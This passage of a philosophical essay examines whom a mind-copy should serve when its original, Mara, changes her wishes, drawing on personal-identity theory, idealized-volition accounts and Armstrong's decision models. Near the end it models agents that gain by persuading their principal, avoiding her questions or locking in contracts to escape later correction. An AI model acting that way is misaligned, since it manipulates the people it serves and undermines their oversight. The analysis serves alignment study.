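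If Lewis is right, A and B jointly gave the order when Mara at thirty said "be loyal to me". According to Sider's *Asymmetric personal identity* (2018), Lewis would treat her "I" as indeterminate between them. What she says about herself is true if it holds of both, false if of neither, and otherwise neither true nor false. So the copy knows what loyalty requires when A and B agree, but there is no fact about what it requires for the land, where they disagree. A plural instruction doesn't help much. The copy can't carry out "do what all of us want" for the land, and it could carry out "do what at least one of us wants" by siding with either.

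Lewis's view implies that A and B both wanted whatever Mara wanted just before the split, so a copy that acts on those wishes favors neither of them. But the view makes the number of people who gave the order depend on what happens years later. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Lewis also counts recording someone's mind as a fission if the recording is later played back, so the first copy would be another of the people who gave the order and could claim a say over the land.

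Nozick holds that a later person is the same as an earlier one if she is the earlier one's *closest continuer*. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains that if two people continue the earlier person equally closely, neither is her and she no longer exists. Nozick adds that a continuer must be close enough and must have grown out of the earlier person, so if molecules happened to come together into a perfect double of Mara, it would not be her continuer. Nozick doesn't fix how much bodies and minds count towards closeness, and according to the encyclopedia, this depends partly on what the person herself considers most important to who she is.

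When the woman goes home from the scan, a copy that serves the closest continuer will normally serve her, since she has the body as well as the memories. When A and B tie, the copy serves nobody. If something later makes A slightly closer than B, the copy follows only A's wishes. Nozick is unsure about close cases and suggests that a continuer may have to be closer than its rivals by a clear margin.

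Nozick lists several ways to follow someone through a long series of changes. One moves from each stage to that stage's closest continuer. Another identifies the person as whoever is now closest to her as she was at the start. If minds count for more than bodies, a stored copy using the second method would conclude that it was the original and serve itself, because it has changed less than anyone else since the scan.

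### Gaining weight by multiplying

Since none of the three views settles the dispute, the copier has to add a rule. She also has to consider what people will do once they know the rule, because A and B can have themselves copied using only some computing time.

Suppose A scores the gift 10 and keeping the estate 2, as Mara did at thirty, and B scores them 3 and 10, as Mara did at thirty-eight, on the same scale. If the copy gives each person equal weight, the gift wins with an average of 6.5 to 6. B then duplicates herself once, which lowers the gift's average to 5.3 and raises the estate's to 7.3. If A responds by making two duplicates of herself, there are three As and two Bs, and the gift wins again by 7.2 to 5.2. Each side has a reason to keep making duplicates for as long as it can afford the servers.

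Bostrom and Shulman expect the same problem in politics. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of such minds. They also think limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies could be justified, even if those copies have the same moral status as anyone else. Similarly, a copy of Mara could care about the welfare of every duplicate that B makes and still refuse to give them extra votes on the land.

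One way to do this is to give A's branch and B's branch half the weight each, however many people each comes to contain. B's duplicates then share her half, and the gift still wins by 6.5 to 6. But the result now depends on the order of events. If the clinic starts three runs on the first day and two of them come to agree with B, those two have two thirds of the weight. If it starts two runs and B divides an hour later, she and her duplicate have only half, although the same three people may exist in the end. The rule must also cover what happens to a branch's share when everyone in it has died. If the share passes to the other branch, each side gains by deleting its rivals.

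A coin toss would avoid adding up scores. Sider imagines people who regularly divide, with one successor waking in a red room and the other in a blue one. Someone who had divided many times would remember waking in red rooms about half the time, and Sider thinks she could reasonably feel 50 percent confident of waking in a red room next. Tossing a coin between A and B would give each the same 50 percent chance that such a person might expect. But if every successor gets an equal chance, B can still improve her side's odds by copying herself.

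The table below compares the main rules, assuming that the estate stays as it is if the copy does nothing when the leases end.

| Rule | What happens to the land when A and B disagree | What extra successors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Act only when everyone agrees | No transfer, so B gets her way | One person who holds out can block any act |
| Serve neither | No transfer | One extra run of the original file can stop the copy acting |
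| Serve the nearest successor | The nearer one decides, and nobody does in a tie | A twin of the nearest can create a tie |
| Equal weight for each person | The gift wins narrowly | One duplicate of B reverses the result |
| Equal weight for each branch | The gift wins narrowly | Nothing after the split, but the number of runs at the start matters |
| Follow the last shared wishes unless everyone agrees on a change | What Mara wanted just before the split | Block a change, but not force one |

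The nearest-successor rule gives B no reason to duplicate herself, since two runs of the same file would only tie. But someone who dislikes A's instructions can exploit the rule by pausing her, saving her and restarting her twice. The two new As tie, so the copy stops listening to both.

Following the last shared wishes is the option least vulnerable to someone making more copies. B can't outvote a woman who no longer exists by making more Bs. An outsider can still start another run and persuade it to object, but that only keeps the old wishes in force. However, if A and B both come to think those wishes were foolish but can't agree on what to do instead, the copy would carry out a plan that nobody alive supports.

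Mara could also try to prevent the dispute by arranging for her successors to care equally about each other. Shulman expects a maker who cares equally about both to want this. If A and B each add the other's scores to their own, both get 13 for the gift and 12 for keeping the estate. Both then prefer the gift, and B has no reason to make more copies of herself.

This works only if they give weight to each other's views about the land, and they could care about each other without doing that. A might love B like a sister and gladly pay for her server, but still think she is wrong to keep land that other people farm.

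### When the woman dies

If Mara dies at thirty-eight and leaves the first copy as her only successor, a fixed-aims copy can carry on as before and give the land away when the leases end.

Once Mara is dead, a tracking copy has no present wishes to follow. The copier could tell it to follow her last wishes, but some of those may have depended on her being alive. Suppose she had decided at thirty-eight to keep the estate because she liked the income. That reason for refusing the gift no longer applies after her death. The copy should ask what she wanted to happen to the land after she died, and she may have wanted the families to have it then. If she never thought about it, the copy must work out what she would have wanted, which is a form of idealized loyalty.

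The nearest-successor rule could have an even stranger result after Mara dies, because her nearest successor may be her copy. Nozick considers a patient whose old body lives on for a while after half of the brain has been moved into a new one. He thinks the patient could survive in the new body if the old one lives for only a minute more, but if it lives for three years, the patient dies with it and the duplicate "does not suddenly become the person". Mara and her copy have lived side by side for eight years, so by this standard the copy doesn't inherit her position. This is a better result, because a copy that became the original when Mara died would have a reason to hasten her death.

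Philosophers have long disagreed about whether carrying out Mara's wishes after she dies still benefits her. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg, for example, hold that the dead have interests we can serve, while Ernest Partridge denies it.

The argument that the dead have interests starts from wishes about things we never experience. Suppose Mara is alive when the leases end, but on a long voyage and out of contact, and the copy fails to transfer the land. Her plan has failed even if she never hears about it. If that is bad for her, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be bad for her if she had died on the ship an hour earlier. On this view, the living Mara is the one who gains or loses. The copy's failure doesn't change how she felt, but it does make it true that she gave years of her life to a plan that came to nothing.

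Those who think the dead have no interests can ask when she is worse off. Before her death the leases have not ended, and afterwards she no longer exists. They can still hold that we should keep promises to the dead, because the families may have relied on the gift and living people want to know that others will respect their wishes after they die.

The disagreement depends partly on what makes a life go well. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes three kinds of theory. If only happiness counts, nothing the copy does after Mara's death can benefit her. If the fulfillment of her desires counts, the gift might benefit her. But one version of the desire theory counts only desires about one's own life, so the answer would depend on whether Mara's wish was about her life's work or simply about the families. The third kind of theory lists things that are good or bad for people whether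 or not they want them, and Parfit's examples of bad things include being deceived. Such a theory could count the failure of a life's project as bad for someone, but it doesn't have to.

Whether the instruction mentions wishes or interests matters to the copier. A copy that serves Mara's *wishes* can carry out the ones she had at thirty, or the ones she left behind, whether or not this benefits her. If it serves her *interests* and becomes convinced that the dead have none, it has no reason left to do anything about the land. Idealized loyalty can lead to either result, because it can mean doing "what she would want" or "what would be good for her", and the first is easier to apply after her death.

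Bostrom and Shulman cautiously suggest there is a "colorable claim" that we can benefit the dead, which we might do by carrying out their wishes, promoting their values or building more or less accurate replicas of them. They find it very plausible that past generations should get at least some consideration in dividing humanity's future resources, for example more than 1 percent of humanity's share. For Mara, these ways of benefiting her could conflict. Her last wish might be to leave the estate to a niece, while her lifelong values might favor the families and a replica could want something else.

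### Waking an earlier Mara

A backup makes the replica a practical option. Suppose Mara dies at thirty-eight, and the clinic puts the state she saved at thirty into a new body and wakes it. The restored Mara has never wanted to keep the estate, and she asks the copy when the families are getting their land.

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes an AI person called Shriya who dies while parachuting, and a backup from five months earlier replaces her. For the new Shriya, it is as if she had fallen asleep in March and woken in August. She gets the old Shriya's possessions, but in July the old Shriya had promised to give some lectures in China, and the new one dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel suggests that perhaps she should give them if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it is from her childhood. Death and being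 the "same person" would become matters of degree.

Mara's backup is eight years old. If the restored Mara doesn't have to keep the promises the older Mara made after the scan, it would be odd if she could cancel the older Mara's decisions about the land. She can't disown those eight years to avoid the promises and still claim the older woman's authority over the land.

Shriya also has an argument that bears on the first copy. She was installed from a March backup and may face prison for crimes her earlier self committed in July. She points out that if someone had installed her in a second body straight after the backup, nobody would hold her responsible for what the other Shriya did later, and that the only difference is the delay. Someone did start Mara's copy straight after the scan. If the restored Mara counts as the original because she comes from that saved state, the copy had the same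 claim eight years ago. The restored Mara looks more like another copy-sibling than like the dead woman come back.

Sider's paper describes a man called Mitty who leads a dull life by day and fights crime by night. At night he remembers his days, but by day he remembers nothing of his nights. Sider argues that Nighttime Mitty *was* Daytime Mitty, although Daytime Mitty *will not be* Nighttime Mitty. Memory ties a later self to an earlier one, while intention and anticipation tie an earlier self to a later one, and one kind of tie can exist without the other. The restored Mara is a good representative of the Mara who made the backup, because she remembers being thirty and that earlier Mara could look forward to waking from it. But she is a poor representative of the Mara who died, because she remembers nothing of being thirty-eight and the older woman's intentions can reach her only by letter.

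If a tracking copy obeys her anyway, restoring her gives it the same instructions that a fixed-aims copy has. Anyone who wants the gift then has a reason to want the older woman dead and the younger one restored. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay raises a similar problem about punishment. If restored people aren't liable for what they did after their last backup, someone who doesn't mind being restored can commit a crime and then revert to the backup. The reader concludes that the new Shriya must face punishment for the old one's crimes.

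The older Mara can deal with this while she is alive by telling the copy whether a restored self may give it orders. If she leaves no instructions, the copy could treat what the restored Mara says about the land as good evidence of what Mara wanted at thirty, and still treat the older woman's decisions as the latest. The restored Mara would still need a home and money, and the older woman might have wanted her to have them. Lewis discusses "survival insurance" from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which people regularly record their minds for use after a fatal accident. It satisfies the weak wish that at least one of us survives. If Mara kept paying for her backup for that reason, she wanted someone to live on, but it doesn't follow that she wanted that person to overrule her.

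### How much can imagined cases settle?

W. V. Quine doubted that philosophers could learn much about personal identity from science fiction. He wrote that asking what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances suggests that words have a force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". In a note to his paper on Lewis, Parfit agrees but thinks such cases have another use, because our reactions to them reveal what we believe about ourselves. When the philosopher Roderick Chisholm considered dividing in two, it seemed clear to him that "Will I be Lefty?" must have a yes-or-no answer, even if every ordinary test of identity failed. Parfit thinks many of us share this belief and that it is false.

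It doesn't matter much that surgeons may never be able to divide a whole brain. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that this impossibility would matter only if it showed us something about what we are. The division of one person's consciousness into two streams, which might have seemed deeply impossible, has already happened in patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons disconnected. Similarly, a copier can discover without a working scanner that "serve Mara" gives no answer when A and B disagree, or that one duplicate can reverse a vote, because those results depend on how she words the rule.

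Our reactions are less reliable when we ask who *deserves* the copy's loyalty. Sider suggests that someone about to divide for the first time might find it hard to look forward to anything afterwards, whereas someone who has divided many times would expect to wake up in a recovery room as usual. If experience can change the reaction that much, the sympathies of people who have never divided, which so far is everyone, are weak evidence about what A and B owe each other. But the copier can say in the instruction whom she means by "Mara" after a split or a restoration, as a lawyer defines a term in a contract, so she doesn't have to discover what the name already means.

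## Loyalty to what the original would want under ideal conditions

Mara at thirty and Mara at thirty-eight still disagree, even after "Mara" is carefully defined. She might hope to avoid choosing between them by telling the copy to do what she would want if she knew all the facts and reasoned well. Their dispute would then become a question a clever copy could investigate.

In simple cases, we expect this kind of loyalty from any helper. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but guesses wrong and asks for box A. A friend who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls the request for A Fred's decision, and says that his *volition* is for B. The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one that we just say "Fred wants box B". The case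 of Mara's land needs a longer extrapolation.

### The informed adviser

Philosophers have used the same idea to define what is good for a person. On a *full-information account*, something is good for you if you would want it once you knew all about your options and what they would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage won't benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet would benefit from eating it if he would love the taste.

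An informed self, however, has different needs from the actual person. A forum article by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but her informed self already knows and so doesn't want to look it up. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton dealt with such cases by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

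Suppose the informed Mara understands opera well enough that she would gladly go every evening, while the actual Mara falls asleep in the first act. A copy that gave Mara whatever her informed self wants for herself would buy her a season ticket. A copy that followed Railton would ask what the informed Mara wants for the actual Mara, and might book her a table at a restaurant instead.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out a limit on this advice. A person's informed self can't want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so she must be able to reach the desire rationally. The advice therefore depends on what her informed self could reliably convey to her. A copy doesn't have this limit, since it can act on facts that Mara will never hear. The copier should adjust Railton's question and ask what the informed Mara would want *the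 copy to do* for the actual Mara.

### Extrapolating one person's volition

Yudkowsky's essay is about an AI that would serve humankind as a whole by acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, wherever those wishes agree. For one person, we can drop the requirement that people agree. Each of the four conditions changes Mara in a different way.

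If Mara knew more, she would know about the land taxes, and if she thought faster, she might find a better way to protect the families. If she were more the person she wishes she were, she would lose motives she disapproves of. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Similarly, Mara may say the tenants would ruin the land when she really resents them for never thanking her. If she thinks such resentment is petty, the extrapolation would leave it out.

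The phrase "grown up farther together" brings in other people, because a Mara who made all her decisions in isolation would be a poor guide to the Mara who lives among neighbors. But someone has to choose those people. Ten more years among her tenants might lead her to give the land away, while ten years among other landowners might lead her to keep it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to the ideal conditions. These would remove a passing temptation to spend the rent on a yacht, but not a settled loss of interest in the tenants.

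Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is high when the result is unpredictable. *Muddle* is high when the result is self-contradictory, as with someone who would complain whether or not you gave her a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. She would readily agree with a result at short distance, need long education and argument at medium distance, and find the result incomprehensible at long distance.

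As an idealized self becomes more remote from the original, its instructions to do something should lose weight faster than its warnings. Suppose our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but is probably a reason to stop people from destroying it. Likewise, a copy could act on a warning it couldn't explain to Mara and refuse to let a developer pave over the estate, but it shouldn't devote the estate to a purpose she can't understand.

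When an extrapolation is too uncertain, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop or call a programmer. A forum page also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as adding that when there are several possible end points, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them itself. Mara's copy can't keep her options open just by stopping, because if the leases run out, she keeps the land. It could renew them for a year, which would at least postpone the choice.

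### Can one adviser judge every life?

The idealized Mara has to know what it would be like to keep the land and what it would be like to have given it away. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that this whole approach is unworkable. One example is comparing all your possible first kisses. After a few, you can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. An idealized adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view differs from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane.

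Connie Rosati makes a similar argument, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. She argues that the sort of person who can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others can't also appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality on which to base a preference. Mara's adviser faces much the same problem if Mara has simply become bored by the tenants' troubles. The adviser must know firsthand what it is like to care about those troubles and to find them tedious, and then judge from some third point of view.

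Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. Rosati's arguments also apply only to accounts that require *all* the facts about a person's options, so we could require just the facts the person is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that these accounts can't guide us on what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting personal ideals among those motives. This helps Mara at thirty, whose ideals include never losing interest in the tenants, but she may have different ideals by thirty-eight.

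crazy88's article avoids the single adviser altogether. It proposes a parliament of simulated versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and make trades. No member has to live every life, although this also means that no member can compare them all. The article warns that if most of the possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad".

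The allocation of seats could decide the result for Mara. Suppose she changed her mind just before her thirty-eighth birthday, and none of her earlier or later selves would switch sides after learning more. A parliament with one Mara for each birthday from thirty to forty would vote eight to three for the gift. If only the last five birthdays had seats, it would vote three to two to keep the estate.

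A parliament does not clearly solve another objection. An idealized self might see the actual person's life as we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Yudkowsky's rule about distance gives the copier some protection, because the copy should give very little weight to an instruction as drastic as ending Mara's life when it comes from a self she can barely understand.

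### Why correct her wishes at all?

In *Why Idealize?*, which Sobel's 2009 paper sets out at length, David Enoch questions the point of idealizing someone's wishes. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, you would have no reason to improve the watch. Likewise, if Mara's wishes make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to correct them. Idealizing seems to make sense only if there is already a right answer that her wishes are supposed to track.

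Sobel replies that correcting someone's information gives her a more accurate picture of her options. Experts testing which ice cream you like best may cleanse your palate between samples and vary the order without having any view about which flavor you should prefer. If your picture of an option is false, your desire is in a sense for the option as you imagine it, not as it is. Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In a talk on the same debate, Dorsey argued that theories based on our attitudes do require idealizing, but not in the way most of their defenders suppose.

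A copier doesn't need to settle this debate, since she can ask her copy to correct her mistakes regardless of what makes things good for her. But if Sobel's reply is the reason for idealizing, it supports only part of what Yudkowsky proposes. It justifies telling the idealized Mara about the taxes and giving her a vivid sense of life with and without the rent, but not making her kinder or more patient, which would change what she cares about. If the two Maras still disagree when both have an accurate picture, the part of the idealization that Sobel's reply justifies won't reconcile them.

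### Too many ways to idealize

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has been sympathetic to idealizing accounts of value, worries that they don't give a single answer. A mind with full information would be very unlike a human one, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its favorite world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines, but it can't explain the appeal to him. When he feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, it tells him that choosing that world would be a ridiculous mistake. The larger mind may have seen something precious that he can't, or it may have become an alien that happens to have grown out of him.

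Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her, which raises the question of whether her idealized self should have read it. The order in which someone gets the same information may also matter. If Mara reads the novel and then spends a winter with her tenants, she may see them as a nuisance, but if she spends the winter with them first, she may find the novel silly.

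We could look for a procedure for idealizing Mara that is correct whatever she thinks of it, but the facts don't determine, for instance, how much weight to give intuition against consistency. We could use the procedure she actually favors, but she may be torn between several, or favor one that makes a mistake permanent. Using the procedure she would favor if idealized is circular, and it excludes very little, because someone who has been brainwashed may well approve of the brainwashing.

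Carlsmith allows that the procedures might converge, or at least agree on some things. Hardly any of our plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example. But he prefers to treat idealized selves as advisers, who have no authority over us until we choose to listen. This suits a person deciding for herself, but a copy that picks which idealized Mara to listen to is making that choice for her.

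### Six starting points for Mara

The copier already had to choose a person and a date to use the formula u*(Mara, base time, w), and now she must also choose a procedure.

Some starting points are plainly bad. Yudkowsky notes that if we extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old infant's mind, the result might not be a human adult, because the idea that infants should grow into adults comes from their genes and parents. People with Alzheimer's disease might lack the complexity to want the rescue that others would want for them. Mara may have several reasonable starting points that lead to different results. The table extends her story with invented details. An employer edits her at thirty-eight, and the clinic starts successors A and B from a scan made the day before. They then live apart for a year.

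| Starting point | Her wish | Her advice with full information |
|---|---|---|
| Mara at 30 | Give the families the deeds | Put the land in a trust that the families control, to avoid the taxes |
| Mara at 35, who has grown used to the income | Keep the estate | Keep it, but repair the roofs before the tenants leave |
| Mara the day before the edit, who has taken up bird-watching | Restore the marsh | Make the whole estate a nature reserve |
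| Mara after the edit | Sell to her employer | Sell to her employer for twice the price |
| A, who has spent the year talking to the families | Divide the land | Farms on the dry ground and a reserve on the marsh |
| B, who has spent the year reading about global poverty | Sell at auction | Sell at auction and pay for clinics abroad |

Full information improves each plan but doesn't turn it into any of the others, because these Maras care about different things.

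The answer in the fourth row depends on how thoroughly the employer edited her. With full information, she would know about the edit. If she still hates being manipulated, she will probably reject the wish to sell and may recommend the nature reserve again. If the employer also removed that hatred, she may not mind. Idealization can therefore undo an edit only if the edit leaves her some reason to object to it.

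If the copier doesn't specify a starting point for the idealization, the copy may start from itself without noticing. It remembers being Mara, so the easiest way for it to guess what she would want with more information is to ask what *it* would want. After eight years of separate life, that tells it what an idealized version of itself would want, which may differ from what an idealized Mara would want.

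Starting from Mara's present state also fails the non-interference test, because the copy could change the result by changing her first, perhaps by leaving the egoist novel on her bedside table. Starting from her state at a past date avoids this problem.

All six answers would agree if the starting points differed only in mistakes that the procedure corrects, and if the order of the corrections didn't matter. This strong assumption might hold because there is a moral truth that every well-informed person would come to accept, but Yudkowsky thinks a single unifying theory of this kind is quite unlikely. Such a truth would also make loyalty to Mara pointless, since the copy would get the same answer by idealizing her employer. Alternatively, Mara's character might have a stable core that every reasonable procedure brings out. If she saved her state every year, the copy could extrapolate from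 each saved state and see whether the results agree.

Partial agreement would still be useful. None of the six would want the fields neglected while lawyers argue, so the copy can hire someone to tend them before it knows who should own them.

### Her wishes and her interests

Even if all the idealized Maras agreed, what they wanted might not be good for her. Mara at thirty could know exactly how much she will lose by making the gift and still want to make it. Sobel argues elsewhere that a theory leaves no room for clear-headed self-sacrifice if it doesn't distinguish wishes connected with a person's own well-being from her other wishes. A copy that serves Mara's idealized *wishes* would help her make the sacrifice, while one that serves only her own good might try to prevent it, even when she is thirty and nobody has changed her mind.

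Parfit distinguishes several theories of well-being, and those based on happiness or on a list of goods, such as health and friendship, don't depend on Mara's wishes. A copy loyal to her interests in this sense would act somewhat like a trustee managing a child's money. It would protect her income, keep reminding her to look after her heart and help her stay in touch with her friends. It wouldn't need to imagine an ideal Mara or decide whether her earlier or later wishes count, and a change of mind would matter only if it affected how well her life went. Courts apply a loosely similar best-interests standard to some people who can't decide for themselves.

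This reading is stable because it ignores much of what Mara cares about. She made the copy to carry out a plan for other people, and a copy that served only her interests would have no reason to carry it out unless the plan was good for her. Someone would also have to write the list of goods, and Mara at thirty might write one that she rejects at fifty. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes the appeal of desire-based theories to the thought that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own goals.

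On one intermediate view, presented in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. If Mara keeps the estate and loves her life there, the fact that she would have despised it at thirty doesn't make it worse for her. The view is less reassuring after an edit, since the employer may also have made sure that she loves her new life.

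### Does "want" already mean an idealization?

Most people who tell a helper to do what they want don't say whether they mean their present or idealized wishes. Christiano and Dai discussed this ambiguity in comments on Christiano's definition of an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants.

Dai pointed out that H may misunderstand H's own values and want the AI to do something harmful. An AI that tried to do it would fit the definition, but one that found out and satisfied H's "true/normative values" would be much more aligned. Christiano replied that they might just be miscommunicating, because he already meant "want" in an idealized sense and adding "true" to "values" was only emphasis. He also argued that people ordinarily use "want" in an at least mildly idealized sense. If someone is trying to get you what you want and fails to tell you something that would completely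 change your mind, we would normally say they made a mistake.

Dai answered that both "want" and "values" usually mean a person's current understanding of what she wants. Christiano had also written about people's values evolving and their preferences about how this happens. That use fits current values better, since it makes little sense to want your true values to change. Dai recommended adding adjectives to make the meaning clear.

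Dai's advice is better for someone making a copy, because the two meanings of "want" call for different responses when Mara objects to what the copy is doing. Suppose she has told it to do what she wants, and she now says, "I want you to stop." The copy should stop if "want" means her present wishes, but if it means an idealization, the copy first has to work out whether the ideal Mara would want it to stop. Christiano is still right that we expect helpers to correct obvious mistakes.

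### Is it loyal to overrule her?

Suppose Mara at thirty-eight tells the copy to keep the estate, and the copy concludes that with full information she would give it away. If it makes the transfer anyway, it could claim to be acting for her, as Fred's friend acts for him by handing him box B. If she reached for a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, a loyal friend would knock it out of her hand. The copy would be relying on her values rather than its own, and at thirty she asked it to look past her mistakes. Obedience can also be poor help. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that tries to warn Fred that his wish is dangerous, is told to stop talking back, and grants it. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between the genie and a bullet.

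Yet Yudkowsky thinks humans should follow a stricter rule with one another. A helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thinks humans are too unreliable at extrapolating, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He makes an exception for parents and children, and says genies need different precautions from humans.

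Mara's copy has a human mind, so it inherited her capacity for self-deception along with her ideals. It also remembers wanting the gift. If it concludes that the ideal Mara agrees with the Mara it remembers being, the living Mara has good reason to be suspicious. She may also be using the decision to work out what sort of person she is going to be, and the copy would take that away from her by deciding for her.

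Much depends on whether she has heard the copy's reasons. If the copy discovers an hour before the deadline that she has misread the tax law, can't reach her, and is confident that she would agree at once, acting on the correction is loyal. If she has read the accounts, listened to the tenants and still said no, the copy can only claim that she would agree after an education she hasn't had. Giving the land away might then be loyal to the thirty-year-old, or even do the older Mara some good, but the copy could hardly claim to be doing what the older Mara wanted. Her refusal is also evidence that the copy is wrong about what she would want under ideal conditions.

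The copy's methods matter too. Yudkowsky lists several things a friend could do for Fred, including advising him to ask for the other box, opening both so he can look, and quietly moving the diamond into the box he chose. The first two leave the choice with him. The copy could show Mara its reasoning and ask for another year to persuade her, whereas a secret transfer would take the decision away from her.

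If Mara dies before the leases end, the copy has no living person to overrule, so the charge of paternalism is much weaker. But her death also removes the only person who could have told the copy that it had misjudged her.

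## Installing a reading: decision models and training experiments

Even if Mara successfully installs the reading she picks, the copy may behave in ways she didn't expect. Decision models can show what a copy would do if it pursued a given reading as well as possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether training would produce that reading, and so far researchers have run them only on artificial agents.

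### When it pays to change her mind

A tracking copy scores results by the wishes Mara ends up with, so it can sometimes score higher by changing her wishes than by carrying them out. Suppose her relatives contest the gift and the copy can get only some of the farms transferred, which scores 6 by her present wishes. If it instead persuades her to want the estate left in her own name, leaving things alone scores 10, minus 1 for the effort of persuading her. Since 9 is higher than 6, the copy persuades her.

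A fixed-aims copy scores outcomes by her wishes at thirty, so an estate that stays in her name is worth 0. Persuasion then scores −1, and the copy goes to court. An idealized copy with a past base time has no reason to persuade her either, though it may score the results differently.

Both of these copies may still interfere in other ways. Suppose a friend has an even chance of talking Mara out of the gift, in which case she would block it. The fixed-aims copy expects to score 3 if it does nothing about the friend, and 5 if it keeps the friend away, after a 1-point deduction for doing so. An idealized copy that is sure the ideal Mara favors the gift has the same reason to keep the friend away, unless the ideal Mara would object to that.

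A second kind of tracking copy would score the future by the wishes Mara has *when it makes its plans*. This copy has no reason to talk her out of the gift, because she wants it today. But if it foresees that she will change her mind next year, it has a reason to sign an irrevocable contract this year. It would always serve Mara's present wishes, partly by preventing her from acting on later ones. The instruction "do what I want now" could describe either kind of copy.

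### Cake or death

Armstrong illustrates similar failures with an agent that is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths and considers each equally likely. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which it should value, and it will adopt their answer.

Suppose the agent judges outcomes by its present, evenly divided values. One cake then counts 0.5 and three deaths count 1.5. If it asks, it expects to make one cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time, for an average score of 1. It can score 1.5 by causing three deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong attributes this to the agent judging its future acts by its present values, although it will have different values by then. If it uses the values it will have learned, one cake counts 1 when cake is right and three deaths count 3 when death is right. Asking then averages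 2, so the agent asks.

This correction doesn't help if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5. In the same way, Mara's copy might suspect that she has changed her mind about the gift, and stop answering the phone so it can keep treating her wishes as uncertain.

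Armstrong's remedy is a rule called *conservation of expected ethics*, under which nothing the agent does may change, on average, how likely it thinks each set of values is to be correct. If it knows which answer it will hear, it must already believe that answer. The rule must also hold given any further fact. Otherwise, an agent that expects to hear "the right option is the harder one" will avoid hearing it, even before it knows which option is harder. Armstrong doesn't know how to design such an agent in general and says the rule may be too strong to be useful.

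For Mara's copy, the rule amounts to treating her answers as evidence about something the copy can't alter. It can't alter her wishes at thirty, or what she would have wanted at thirty with full information. But it can alter the wishes she will have when the leases end, because persuading her to keep the estate makes her actually want to keep it. A tracking copy that can persuade her therefore breaks the rule even if it never deceives itself about what she wants.

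### Making the copy indifferent

Armstrong's other proposal removes the reward for influencing her. The agent pursues one set of values, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. From then on it uses this score:

v − (what it expected to get from v) + (what it expected to get from u)

In Mara's case, the copy expects 6 from pursuing the gift and 10 from serving a Mara who wants to keep her estate. If she changes her mind, its expected score becomes 10 − 10 + 6, which is still 6. It therefore gains nothing by persuading her or by keeping her friend away, and persuading her would lower its score by 1. After the switch, the two added terms are constants and don't affect its choices, so it pursues her new wish as fully as it did the old one.

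An indifferent copy has no reason to make sure Mara can reach it, and might cancel the phone line to save the fee. It could also set up assistants that never update their aims. Because it plans as if its current aim will last forever, it will give up any amount of what it may later value for a slight gain now. If Mara says she will announce her final decision tomorrow, it may still sign the irrevocable contract today.

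The agent is indifferent only to the kinds of change its makers have programmed it to accept, so Mara must still decide whether instructions she gives after her employer has edited her should count.

### Eight objectives for changing wishes

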